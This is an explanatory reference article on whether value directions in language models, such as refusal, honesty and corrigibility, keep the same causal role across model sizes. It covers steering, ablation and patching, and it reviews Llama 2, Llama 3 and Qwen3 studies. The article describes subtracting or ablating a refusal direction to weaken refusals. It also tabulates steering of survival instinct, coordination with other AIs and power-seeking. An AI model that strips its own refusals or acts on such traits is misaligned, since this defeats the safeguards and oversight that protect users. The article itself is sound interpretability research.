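# Whether a value representation keeps the same causal role as language models grow

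## What it means for a value representation to have a causal role

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next. The network represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers track things such as whether an answer is honest or whether a request should be refused. A value representation is a pattern that tracks a value, preference or trait the model can express in its output. Usually the pattern is a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, have several ways of finding these representations.

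The causal role of a value representation is its effect on a model's behavior, meaning which outputs change, and by how much, when somebody adds, removes or swaps the representation. A representation can track a value without affecting behavior, just as a thermometer tracks a room's temperature but, unlike a thermostat, doesn't control the heating. A small model and a large one may both contain a direction that tracks honesty, but finding out whether it affects behavior in the same way in both takes experiments that intervene on the two models.

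Such experiments need a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which outsiders often lack. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared the behavior of six leading systems but had to leave four out of the internal analysis because their weights were unavailable. If a value found in today's models keeps its role in larger ones, that is some evidence that safety findings carry over to systems nobody has yet examined. But if the role changes, a monitor that tracks the honesty direction could keep giving the same readings after the direction no longer affects what the model writes.

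### The residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a vector of fixed length. In Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the vector has 8,192 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 80 of them in this model. Each layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms what is already present at a single token. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum, which in simplified notation is

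h_after = h_before + attention(h_before) + MLP(h_middle),

where h_middle is the vector once attention has made its addition. The running vector h is the residual stream. Traced back to the first layer, it is the token's starting vector plus everything that each part has added since. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization.) A researcher who adds a vector at layer 14 is therefore doing what the layers do anyway, and every later layer can pick the addition up. A later layer can also add something that cancels it.

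None of the 8,192 numbers in the residual stream represents honesty by itself. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, and no operation in the residual stream treats its separate coordinates as special, so it makes sense to look for a trait along a direction that mixes many of them. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the direction is v = (1, 0). The dot product h·v multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. This is how much of v the stream contains. According to the linear representation hypothesis, if v is the direction for a trait, h·v measures roughly how strongly the trait is present, and adding more of v makes the model express more of it.

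Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept, from a weak version, which covers only some. They report support for the weak version and counterexamples to the strong one, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces. They also warn that a direction that steers refusal may not be the only way a model represents refusal, and may capture only part of that representation. "The honesty direction" always means a direction that some particular method found.

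A direction has meaning only within its own model. Two models can have streams of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates do not correspond. Researchers can compare two models by fitting a map between their streams on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, or by using the same examples to build the direction separately in each model.

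### Building a direction from contrasting answers

The standard recipe is a subtraction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and the other shows its opposite. One of their questions proposes to change the model so that it uses more slang, and asks for its consent: (A) yes, (B) no. The trait here is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. They run the model twice on the same question, once with the letter of the trait answer at the end and once with the other letter. Each time they record the residual stream at the answer letter, at a chosen layer. Then they subtract the second recording from the first and average over many questions:

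v = average of [h(question + trait answer) − h(question + opposite answer)].

The result is called a difference-in-means vector, and using it to change a model's behavior is called contrastive activation addition. For example, suppose there are two questions. The first gives activations of (5, 2) with the trait answer and (1, 3) with the other answer, a difference of (4, −1). The second gives (4, 6) and (2, 5), a difference of (2, 1). The average difference is (3, 0), because the first coordinate increased in both pairs while the changes in the second canceled. Dividing by the length, 3, gives the unit vector (1, 0).

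The two prompts in a pair differ only in their final letter, so their shared topic and wording cancel before the averaging starts. The difference that remains can include more than the trait. Panickssery and colleagues point out that the letters A and B also affect the stream, so if A were always the trait answer, v would partly be a direction for the letter A. The earlier *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one for love and one for hate, so its method could not average out other differences between the prompts.

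The choice of examples also determines what the vector represents. For refusal, researchers often compare a model's average activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it grants. For power-seeking, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, try two sources. One is a set of A/B questions, including one on whether more power and influence would help the model reach its objectives, and the other is a single pair of instructions, to maximize control over decisions or to defer to human authority. The two resulting vectors may differ. A study that compares models of different sizes therefore has to use the same examples for each model, or a difference between examples will look like a difference between models.

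### Why a readable direction may go unused

A common way to look for a value is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the residual stream. A linear probe for truth, for example, is a direction v with a threshold, and it labels a statement true if h·v is above that threshold. If a probe does well on new examples, the residual stream contains the information, but *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argued that this is not evidence either way about whether the model uses it.

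Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, draws a comparison with a printed map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the factory had in stock, but travelers don't use the information about ink to choose a route. Similarly, some information in a network is left over from earlier processing, and no later layer uses it. In other cases, the probe detects something that merely accompanies the property of interest. If the true statements in a data set happen to be longer than the false ones, a truth probe may be detecting length. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a parallel point about brains, that information has no part in producing behavior if it never gets from one area to the rest of the system.

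Even when a model uses a trait, the direction that best detects it can differ from the direction that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker trace this to how widely examples scatter. If honest and dishonest examples differ on average by (2, 1), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 4 and 1 inside each group, the direction that best separates the groups (the Fisher discriminant) divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 1). This direction favors the second coordinate because it is less noisy, even though the groups differ more in the first. The natural candidate for steering is the difference itself, (2, 1), because that is how the stream shifts between the two kinds of example.

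A direction's influence also depends on what lies downstream of it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, ask how much a small push along v raises the probability of the words that express a concept, and show that to a first approximation the answer is a product:

effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

The matrix J describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in h. The list r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The spread σ and the correlation both weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the later layers respond to movement along v. The second, responsiveness, is close to zero when the concept's words are either very unlikely or nearly certain in the present context. The third, alignment, is whether the response favors those words or others. When alignment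 is negative, the push suppresses the concept. Because the three factors are multiplied, the push has little effect if any one of them is near zero.

J, which summarizes the rest of the network, appears in two of the factors, so the same direction can have a different influence when the later layers differ. A larger model has different later layers, so a matching readout does not guarantee a matching effect. Similarly, in Yetman's example of the Toronto map, the map is accurate for everyone who uses it, but a person who lines it up backwards against the compass gets lost as reliably as other people arrive.

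### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds the direction to the stream:

h′ = h + αv.

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the new stream is (5, 4) when α = 2 and (1, 4) when α = −2. The dose is the length of the added vector, which is easiest to compare across models as a fraction of the original stream's length (here 2/5, since (3, 4) has length 5). Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. If a positive α brings out more of the trait and a negative α less, adding the direction is enough to change the behavior.

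Changing a model's behavior by pushing it along a direction does not establish that the model relies on that direction when left alone. Barez and colleagues caution that a push can disturb several features at once, or change the behavior through a pathway largely unrelated to the ordinary mechanism. Repeating the experiment with a random direction of the same size is a partial safeguard. If the random push has nearly as much effect, the original result is almost entirely due to the disturbance rather than the chosen direction.

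Directional ablation takes the direction out. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

With v = (1, 0), the stream (3, 4) contains 3 of v, so subtracting 3×(1, 0) leaves (0, 4). The stream (7, 4) also becomes (0, 4), so later layers no longer receive the difference between the two along v. The formula requires v to have length 1. With v = (2, 0), it would turn (3, 4) into (−9, 4), pushing the stream far in the opposite direction. Later layers can add the component back, so Jalal-Kamali removes it at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. If the trait then fades from the output, the behavior depended on the direction.

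An unchanged output is harder to interpret. The model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, or show self-repair, in which later parts make up for what is missing. A changed output needs care as well, because zero is not a neutral value. If ordinary text gives h·v values of around 3, then 0 is itself abnormal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make this point about switching off whole components, and consider it slightly more principled to overwrite a component with its average. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks for a claim that a model uses some kind of information, and they fit values as well as they fit the grammar that was its own subject:

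- the information is present in the model;
- performance falls when it goes;
- performance falls further than when the same amount of random information goes;
- putting the information back brings performance close to its old level.

Activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted prompt puts the Colosseum in the tower's place. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activity, runs the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one piece of the saved activity in place. The measure is usually a logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", and the result is

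(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the patch's score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behavior, and a score of 0 means it had no effect. When the logit differences in the clean and corrupted runs are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so small changes in the patched run cause large changes in the score. This can easily happen in a small model that barely shows the behavior.

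To study a value, a researcher might use two prompts that ask for an opinion of the same poem, one saying the user wrote it and the other saying a stranger did, and a measure that compares words of praise with words of criticism. The researcher can also patch only the part of the stream along v. If the corrupted stream is (3, 4) and the clean one is (−1, 6), the patched stream is (−1, 4). The −1 comes from a real prompt, whereas the experimenter chooses the size of a steering push. Patching therefore tests whether activity that occurs naturally carries the effect, and it tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does.

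Copying clean activity into a corrupted run tests whether that activity is enough to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activity into a clean run tests whether the behavior depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If an output requires two components together, restoring only one does not bring the behavior back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one is sufficient, and corrupting one changes nothing. So if a large model held more spare copies of a value than a small one, corrupting a single copy would have a weaker effect in the large model, even if the value mattered just as much there.

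The choice of measure can mislead in a similar way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Two models with different starting points can therefore show very different changes in probability after the same internal change. Logit differences avoid most of this problem, but they also improve when a patch simply damages the model, because the damage makes the model less confident in the wrong answer.

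### A working definition of "the same causal role"

None of these tests is sufficient alone, so a comparison between models has to combine them. The definition that follows is this reference's own and not an established standard. A value representation has the same causal role in two models when

1. similar inputs activate it in both;
2. removing it costs both models similar behavior;
3. adding it shifts similar behavior in both, at a comparable dose;
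4. the side effects are similar.

The first condition concerns reading. Raw values of h·v have no common scale across models, so the test is whether the same prompts score high and the same prompts score low in both. The wall thermometer would pass this condition and fail the next two. Testing the second condition requires a behavior that both models already show, because flattery can't fall much in a model that flatters its users in only one answer out of fifty. For the third condition, the layer matters as well as the dose. Sadeghi and Becker intervene at about 0.44 of each model's depth, which is layer 14 in two models with 32 layers and layer 21 in one with 48.

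Side effects are on the list because a direction could raise honesty equally in two models but make the prose incoherent in only one. Sadeghi and Becker measure side effects on neutral sentences, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without the push. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If the push changes the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Comparing directions at the same divergence prevents one from appearing more effective merely because it disturbs the model more, though directions that disturb the model equally on neutral text may not do so on the task.

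A direction can meet some of the four conditions without meeting the others. In a larger model, it may satisfy the first and third but fail the second, in which case it can still change the behavior, but the model normally produces that behavior in some other way. "Similar" is also a matter of degree, and any cutoff is partly a convention. Sadeghi and Becker call sharing between models strong if a transferred direction keeps at least 0.8 of the performance of the target model's own direction, and weak if it keeps less than 0.5. They acknowledge that these are round numbers.

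The range of inputs the comparison covers also matters. Yetman holds that a representation should help explain behavior across many tasks, as a map of Toronto helps with a trip between any two points in the city. A value representation could play the same causal role in two models when they answer multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, but different roles in long conversations.

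## Steering Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues tested their steering-vector method on the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's family of conversational models, but not on the 70B version. They wanted to know whether the method worked on behaviors such as refusal, corrigibility and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) added the 70B model in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* to find out whether steering weakens as the model grows. They tested only refusal, using multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it does.

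### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

Ali and colleagues build a difference-in-means vector for refusal at every layer from pairs of answers to questions. One question is a request for help with stealing money. Answer (A) is a refusal to assist with anything illegal or unethical, and answer (B) offers tips. Because averaging shortens vectors, they then rescale the mean difference to the typical length of the individual differences. For example, the differences (4, −1) and (2, 1) have an average length of about 3.18, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3.

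They then add or subtract the vector at one layer, at every token, on a separate set of test questions. They repeat this for every layer of all three models. The score is the change in how often the model picks the refusing answer, compared with the same model without the vector.

The effect was largest at about 0.4 of the model's depth, roughly layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model, 16 of 40 in the 13B and 32 of 80 in the 70B. This agrees fairly well with earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found layer 13 best in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B. But they used the same multiplier at every layer, and they note that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so different layers might need different strengths. The best layer at one strength may therefore not be the best at another.

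Ali and colleagues also found that the best layer for adding the vector and the best layer for subtracting it were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B and the same in the 70B. They suggest that larger models may separate their features more finely. The pattern could easily be chance, since it comes from only three models and the gap is never more than two layers.

### A curve through three points

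Steering moved the answers less in the larger models, and Ali and colleagues describe the decline with an exponential curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·exp(−0.42x).

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the formula to make sense. The curve gives 0.208 for the 7B model, 0.091 for the 13B and 0.081 for the 70B. If these are changes in probability, they are shifts of about 21, 9 and 8 percentage points.

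The formula has three adjustable constants (0.081, 2.4 and 0.42), and the study has three model sizes. A curve of this form can pass through practically any three values that fall with size, so the fit does not test whether the decline is exponential. The power law y = 0.081 + 349·x^(−4.07) gives the same three values to three decimal places, but it predicts 0.58 for a 5B model, while the exponential predicts 0.37. For a 1B model, the exponential predicts a change of 1.66, which is impossible for a probability.

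The floor of 0.081 is no better supported. The exponential term is almost zero at 70 billion parameters, so 0.081 is simply the 70B result, and any forecast that steering levels off there in larger models depends on that one model.

More than nine tenths of the decline in the fitted values occurs between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, the decline is only one percentage point, although the model becomes more than five times larger. The refusal test set of Panickssery and colleagues has 50 questions, so if Ali and colleagues counted answers on the same set, one changed answer would change the score by two points, more than the entire decline from 13B to 70B. The evidence for a decline therefore comes almost entirely from comparing the two smaller models.

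The earlier study, which covers seven behaviors, provides a check on that comparison. The table gives the average probability, over 50 test questions, of the answer that shows each behavior when Panickssery and colleagues subtract the vector at layer 13, leave the model unchanged, or add the vector there.

| Behavior | 7B, subtract | 7B, unsteered | 7B, add | 13B, subtract | 13B, unsteered | 13B, add |
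|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
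| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The difference between subtracting and adding the steering vector is smaller in the 13B model than in the 7B model for six of the seven behaviors and the same for survival instinct. The average difference falls from 0.44 to 0.26. The drop from 7B to 13B therefore occurs for behaviors other than refusal and in more than one group's code. The comparison is weakened because both models received the same multiplier, as in the later study, and because the 13B model was steered a layer or two before its best one.

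Outside the Llama family, steering has shown no consistent trend with model size. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models at 7B and 32B, using a score that combines successful steering with coherent and varied text. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 combinations of data set and method, and the larger in 2. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested everyday concepts in the Pythia family, found that the average effect grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, leveling off from 2.8 billion.

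### Why subtracting refusal works better than adding it

In all three Llama 2 models, subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it. Ali and colleagues suspect that the cause is the models' training with human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. If this training has already pushed refusal close to its maximum, steering can lower it more than raise it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain more exactly why room to move matters. They steered an 8B Llama model toward personas such as narcissism and moral nihilism, and could predict its answers well by assuming that steering at a given strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a behavior. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A behavior that starts at 90% has log-odds of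 about 2.2. Adding 1 raises the probability by 6 points, to 96%, while subtracting 1 lowers it by 13 points, to 77%.

In the refusal row for the 7B model, subtracting lowers the score by 0.32 and adding raises it by 0.15, about half as much. In log-odds, the changes are −1.37 and +1.04, so much of the asymmetry disappears. For the 13B model they are −1.02 and +0.55, and a good part of the asymmetry remains. The conversion is rough because it uses averages over questions. The other behaviors also suggest that the asymmetry depends partly on the starting score. Coordination with other AIs starts low, at 0.30 and 0.22, and adding has the larger effect in both models.

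As the models grow, the difference in log-odds between subtracting and adding refusal falls from 2.41 to 1.57, about the same proportional drop as in plain probabilities. Limited room for the probabilities to change therefore doesn't explain the decline.

Negative steering also can't replace ablation, because subtracting the vector may push the residual stream well past the point where its refusal component is zero.

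### Do larger models drown out the vector?

Steering has a weaker effect in larger models. Ali and colleagues suspect that these models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation comes after it. They compare the vector to a single thought, which counts for less in a longer process of thinking.

Their own results fit this explanation poorly. Steering at 0.4 of the depth leaves about 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. If those layers washed the vector out, the steering effect should fall most between 13B and 70B, where their number doubles. Instead, nearly all of the drop comes between 7B and 13B. Steering should also work best at late layers, since little computation follows them, but the effect peaks before the middle. When Panickssery and colleagues moved the layer-13 vector to other layers of the 7B model, its effect dropped steeply around layer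 17. They think the model may have already used the relevant information by then, so changing it makes no difference.

Several groups have followed an added vector through the later layers of a single model. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) steered a model with learned vectors for different expert roles and measured the angle between the steered and unsteered streams at the last token. The angle grew from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the final one, so the later layers amplified the vector's effect rather than drowning it out. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in a 7B and an 8B model. They compared the shift a vector causes at individual tokens with the average shift, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the 7B model, the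 similarity fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3 and rose again toward the end. The shifts at different tokens therefore kept a common direction at every later layer, though that direction became nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked best at those layers.

There is evidence on the other side too. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage over many steps, and altered its internal sense of how far along it was. After a change at layer 6, the model corrected most of the error, and by the final layers a probe gave nearly the same reading as in an undisturbed run. Extreme changes still left a trace. So later layers can undo a push, at least in that kind of model, and a stronger push may get past them. None of these experiments compares sizes, and none concerns refusal. (Some larger models also recover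 over the course of a long answer, but a one-letter answer gives them no time for that.)

Another possible explanation is that the larger models were steered less strongly relative to their scale. Ali and colleagues set the length of the vector by the typical difference between refusing and complying answers. That difference may be a smaller fraction of the residual stream in one model than in another, in which case the same multiplier steers that model less. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which steers medical concepts, took a strength that works in an 8B Qwen model and applied it to a 4B Gemma model, whose internal differences are far larger. This changed 13 of 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction. A strength matched to the Gemma model's own scale changed 118. Model families probably differ more in this respect than sizes of Llama 2 do, but Wu, Zhao and Chen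 (2026), commenting on the Llama 2 result in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, warn that uncalibrated strengths can produce an apparent decline as easily as an apparent rise.

### Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Hao and colleagues, who include the Llama 2 study's lead author, varied the steering strength as well as the layer. They steered the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct toward the Big Five personality traits, political bias and several safety-related traits, including honesty, corrigibility and power-seeking. The main results are averages over all of these, so they do not show whether, for example, honesty behaves differently from extraversion.

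Hao and colleagues first tested different layers at steering strengths of +1 and −1. Layer 15 worked best in the 8B model and layer 29 in the 70B model, about 47% and 36% of the way through the layers. They then tried strengths from −10 to +10. In the 8B model, the share of answers showing the trait rose up to a strength of about +2 and then fell. In the 70B model, it kept rising until about +6. Both peaks were the same height, and they describe the 70B curve as a horizontally scaled version of the 8B curve.

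Theory predicts a rise followed by a fall. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, the probability of most words climbs to a single peak and then declines as steering strength increases. Past that peak, the model concentrates on a few extreme words. They saw the same pattern in experiments on eleven real models. The peak's position depends on the word and context, so there is no reason to expect models of different sizes to peak at the same strength.

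The equal peaks in Llama 3 may reflect a ceiling. Hao and colleagues note that a model that is already honest 95% of the time can become at most 5 points more honest. Two models that start from similar levels and both get close to the ceiling will show similar peaks, even if one of them could have gone further. The strengths +2 and +6 are multiples of each model's own steering vector, so we can't tell from them which model received the larger push relative to the length of its stream. Hao and colleagues leave the best ratio of steering vector length to stream length as a question for future work.

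Hao and colleagues conclude that steering damages larger models less. Part of their evidence comes from 540 new questions, some offering a choice and some open-ended, which they had another language model, DeepSeek R1, generate to resemble what users ask. A second copy of Llama 3 70B graded each answer for the trait and for coherence. As steering strength increased, coherence fell much more slowly in the 70B model than in the 8B. The grader may give higher grades to text from its own model, and Hao and colleagues did not check its grades against people's.

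Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, suggest the opposite. The table gives the percentage change from the unsteered model's score at a strength of +2. Although its title uses the word "degradation", negative numbers are losses, since the vectors that Hao and colleagues call the best have the highest numbers. With vectors built from a single example, the score fell by 30.7% in the 8B model and by 60.0% in the 70B. With 89 examples, it rose by 3.7% in the 8B model and fell by 8.4% in the 70B. The larger model did worse at all ten sample sizes in the table, even though +2 is well inside its useful range and at the edge of the smaller model's.

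It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two results, though a model can write fluent sentences and still get more exam questions wrong, and the 70B model may have had more knowledge to lose. The gain in the 8B model is also odd, since steering toward extraversion or power-seeking shouldn't improve its knowledge of chemistry. The gain may come from a change in how the model handles the answer format. Resistance to damage seems to depend on the kind of damage, so the side effects of a matched direction (the fourth condition in the working definition) may be milder in a larger model by one measure and worse by another.

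Steering hardly worked on the 540 new questions. At both sizes, answers tended slightly in the right direction at strengths between −2 and +2, and beyond that they mostly just got worse. The equal peaks were therefore limited to questions like those that produced the vectors, and they are not evidence that either model can be made more honest or less power-seeking in ordinary use. The 70B model had a small advantage with vectors built from a single pair of instructions. Adding them moved its multiple-choice answers the intended way, whereas they failed on those questions in the 8B model.

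### What a fixed strength can hide

The Llama 3 curves suggest how a study like the one on Llama 2 could find that steering weakens with model size even when the direction can steer the larger model just as much. Suppose the effect rises linearly with steering strength to a peak of 30 percentage points, reached at +2 in a small model and +6 in a large one. At +1, the small model moves by 15 points and the large one by 5. A researcher who tested only +1 would report that steering had lost two thirds of its effect in the large model, although both models can be moved by 30 points.

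In the curve that Ali and colleagues fitted, the effect falls by about three fifths between 7B and 70B, which is close to this invented example. The match doesn't prove anything, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained differently, the two studies scaled their vectors differently, and Hao and colleagues had no 13B model, the size by which nearly all of the Llama 2 decline had occurred. The weaker response of the larger Llama 2 models has been shown at only one strength, so their refusal direction may be as usable as the one in the 7B model. Finding out would require testing a range of strengths on the original refusal questions, and Ali and colleagues list a stronger vector among the next experiments to try.

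## An apparent rise with size in Qwen3 models that disappears under calibration

A fixed steering strength may have made the larger Llama 2 models look harder to steer than they are. The choice of settings can also make larger models look easier to steer than they are. Wu and colleagues steered a series of Qwen3 models with common default settings, and steering seemed to work better in larger models. When they corrected the settings, they could no longer detect a trend.

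The audit covers 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, but its evidence about size comes from five, the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. These are base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that teaches an assistant when to refuse. The representations are of concepts rather than values, mostly everyday ones such as Paris, Einstein and dolphins, with a few abstract ones such as freedom.

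### How the rise appeared

To compute a vector d for each concept, Wu and colleagues average the residual stream over three to eight sentences about it and subtract the average over ten neutral sentences. Some of the sentences about Paris name the city, and others only describe it, for instance as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The researchers then add d to the residual stream while the model reads neutral prompts like "My favourite ... is", and check whether Paris becomes a more likely continuation.

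The default version multiplies d by the same raw coefficient in every model, adds the result at a fixed layer, and scores the probability of the target word's first token. Measured this way, the effect grew steadily from 0.6B to 14B, and a researcher could easily have reported this growth as an ability that emerges with scale.

The raw coefficient is a poor unit because the length of d, as a fraction of the length of the stream, ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 across the Qwen3 models. The same coefficient could therefore push one model 2.25 times as hard as another, relative to its stream. But this fraction rose and fell as the models grew, so unequal pushes alone would probably have produced an erratic pattern rather than a steady climb.

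The choice of readout also affects the result. A change in probability depends on the starting probability, as it does in activation patching. A first-token score also doesn't compare Paris with other cities, so a push that made every city more likely would count as a success for Paris.

The rise in the Pythia family, which seemed to contradict the Llama 2 result, was measured in a similar way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* also added raw difference vectors and measured the probability of a single token, which rose by 1.1 percentage points in the smallest model and 3.7 in the largest. Unequal steering strength may explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it, because a measurement that involves no steering also rose with size. The share of prompts for which a middle or late layer already pointed to the right word grew from 5.5% to 11.8% over the same range of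 sizes.

### Measuring the push against the stream

The correction is to set the dose as a fraction of the stream's length. Write ‖h‖ for the length of h, and divide d by its own length to get v = d/‖d‖, which has length 1. Adding αv then adds a vector of length α. For this to equal a chosen fraction c of the stream, α has to be c‖h‖, so the intervention is

h′ = h + c‖h‖v.

For the stream (3, 4), c = 0.4 gives the push of (2, 0) from the earlier steering example. In a model where the stream is (30, 40), the same c gives a push of (20, 0), and a raw push of (2, 0) would be a dose of only c = 0.04.

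A fraction is a sensible unit because of the rescaling step that comes before each part of a layer. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the layers work on a normalized copy of the stream, so what they compute depends much more on its direction than on its length. Suppose that v is perpendicular to h. The push then turns the stream by an angle θ with

tan θ = c‖h‖/‖h‖ = c.

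The length cancels, so a given c turns the stream by the same angle in any model: 14° at c = 0.25, 45° at c = 1 and 76° at c = 4.

There is good evidence that the angle carries a concept. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models from 1B to 70B. Probes given the stream scaled to length 1 did about as well as probes given the original, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Length still affected how well the models wrote. Under strong steering, letting the stream grow somewhat longer at the same angle cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length. When v is perpendicular to h, a push of c = 1 turns the stream and makes it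 41% longer.

Other groups have arrived at the same unit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the formula above with each token's own length, because one fixed coefficient can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) steers along a direction that separates moral questions that appeal to a rule from those that appeal to consequences. Although the coefficients differed thirtyfold, 60 in a 7B Qwen model and 2 in an 8B Llama model, both were a relative dose of about 0.14 and had similar effects.

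Another reasonable unit for a push is the natural difference, meaning the difference that ordinary inputs produce in the stream. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers an image-capable model toward fear, measures its pushes against the average difference between threatening and neutral scenes. That difference was 33 to 59 long in a stream 244 to 391 long, so a push of c = 1 would have been about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. In Qwen3, the natural difference is 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream, so c = 1 is about four to eight times the natural difference. The same fraction of the stream can therefore be a different multiple of the natural difference in two models. The fraction is better for comparing how strongly the later layers respond to a push, and the natural difference is better for comparing the effects of ordinary variation in a concept.

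### The opposite concept and random directions

Wu and colleagues also replaced the first-token score. They arranged 24 concepts in 12 pairs, such as Paris with Tokyo, eagle with dolphin and freedom with justice, and measured

log p(target words) − log p(control words).

For Paris, the target words are Paris, France, Eiffel and French, and the control words belong to Tokyo. If a push raises the first term from −8 to −3 and the second from −7 to −6, the score goes from −1 to +3, an effect of +4. If it raises both terms by 3, the effect is zero. With natural logarithms, an effect of +4.5 means the push made the Paris words about 90 times more likely relative to the Tokyo words.

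A concept passes if its own direction raises the score, its partner's direction lowers it, and random directions do neither. The pass rate is the share of concepts that pass.

Random directions are an easier control to beat than the direction for a related concept. A stream has thousands of dimensions, so almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the vector being tested, and therefore almost unrelated to it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that in Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between an anti-sycophancy vector and random directions had a standard deviation of only 0.014. The Tokyo direction is a harder control for the Paris direction, since the two presumably share whatever marks a sentence as being about a famous city.

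### Choosing the layer and strength on other concepts

With equal relative doses, the effect in every Qwen3 model followed an inverted U. It rose with c, peaked at a low or intermediate value and then fell as the push damaged the model's output. This may be because a large push leaves little of the prompt in the stream. At c = 4, a stream that started perpendicular to v lies about 14° from it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in standard transformers, as the strength grows without bound, the output stops depending on the prompt and settles on the words the steering vector favors. In a simplified model, they also show that the loss in general performance grows with the square of the strength at small doses.

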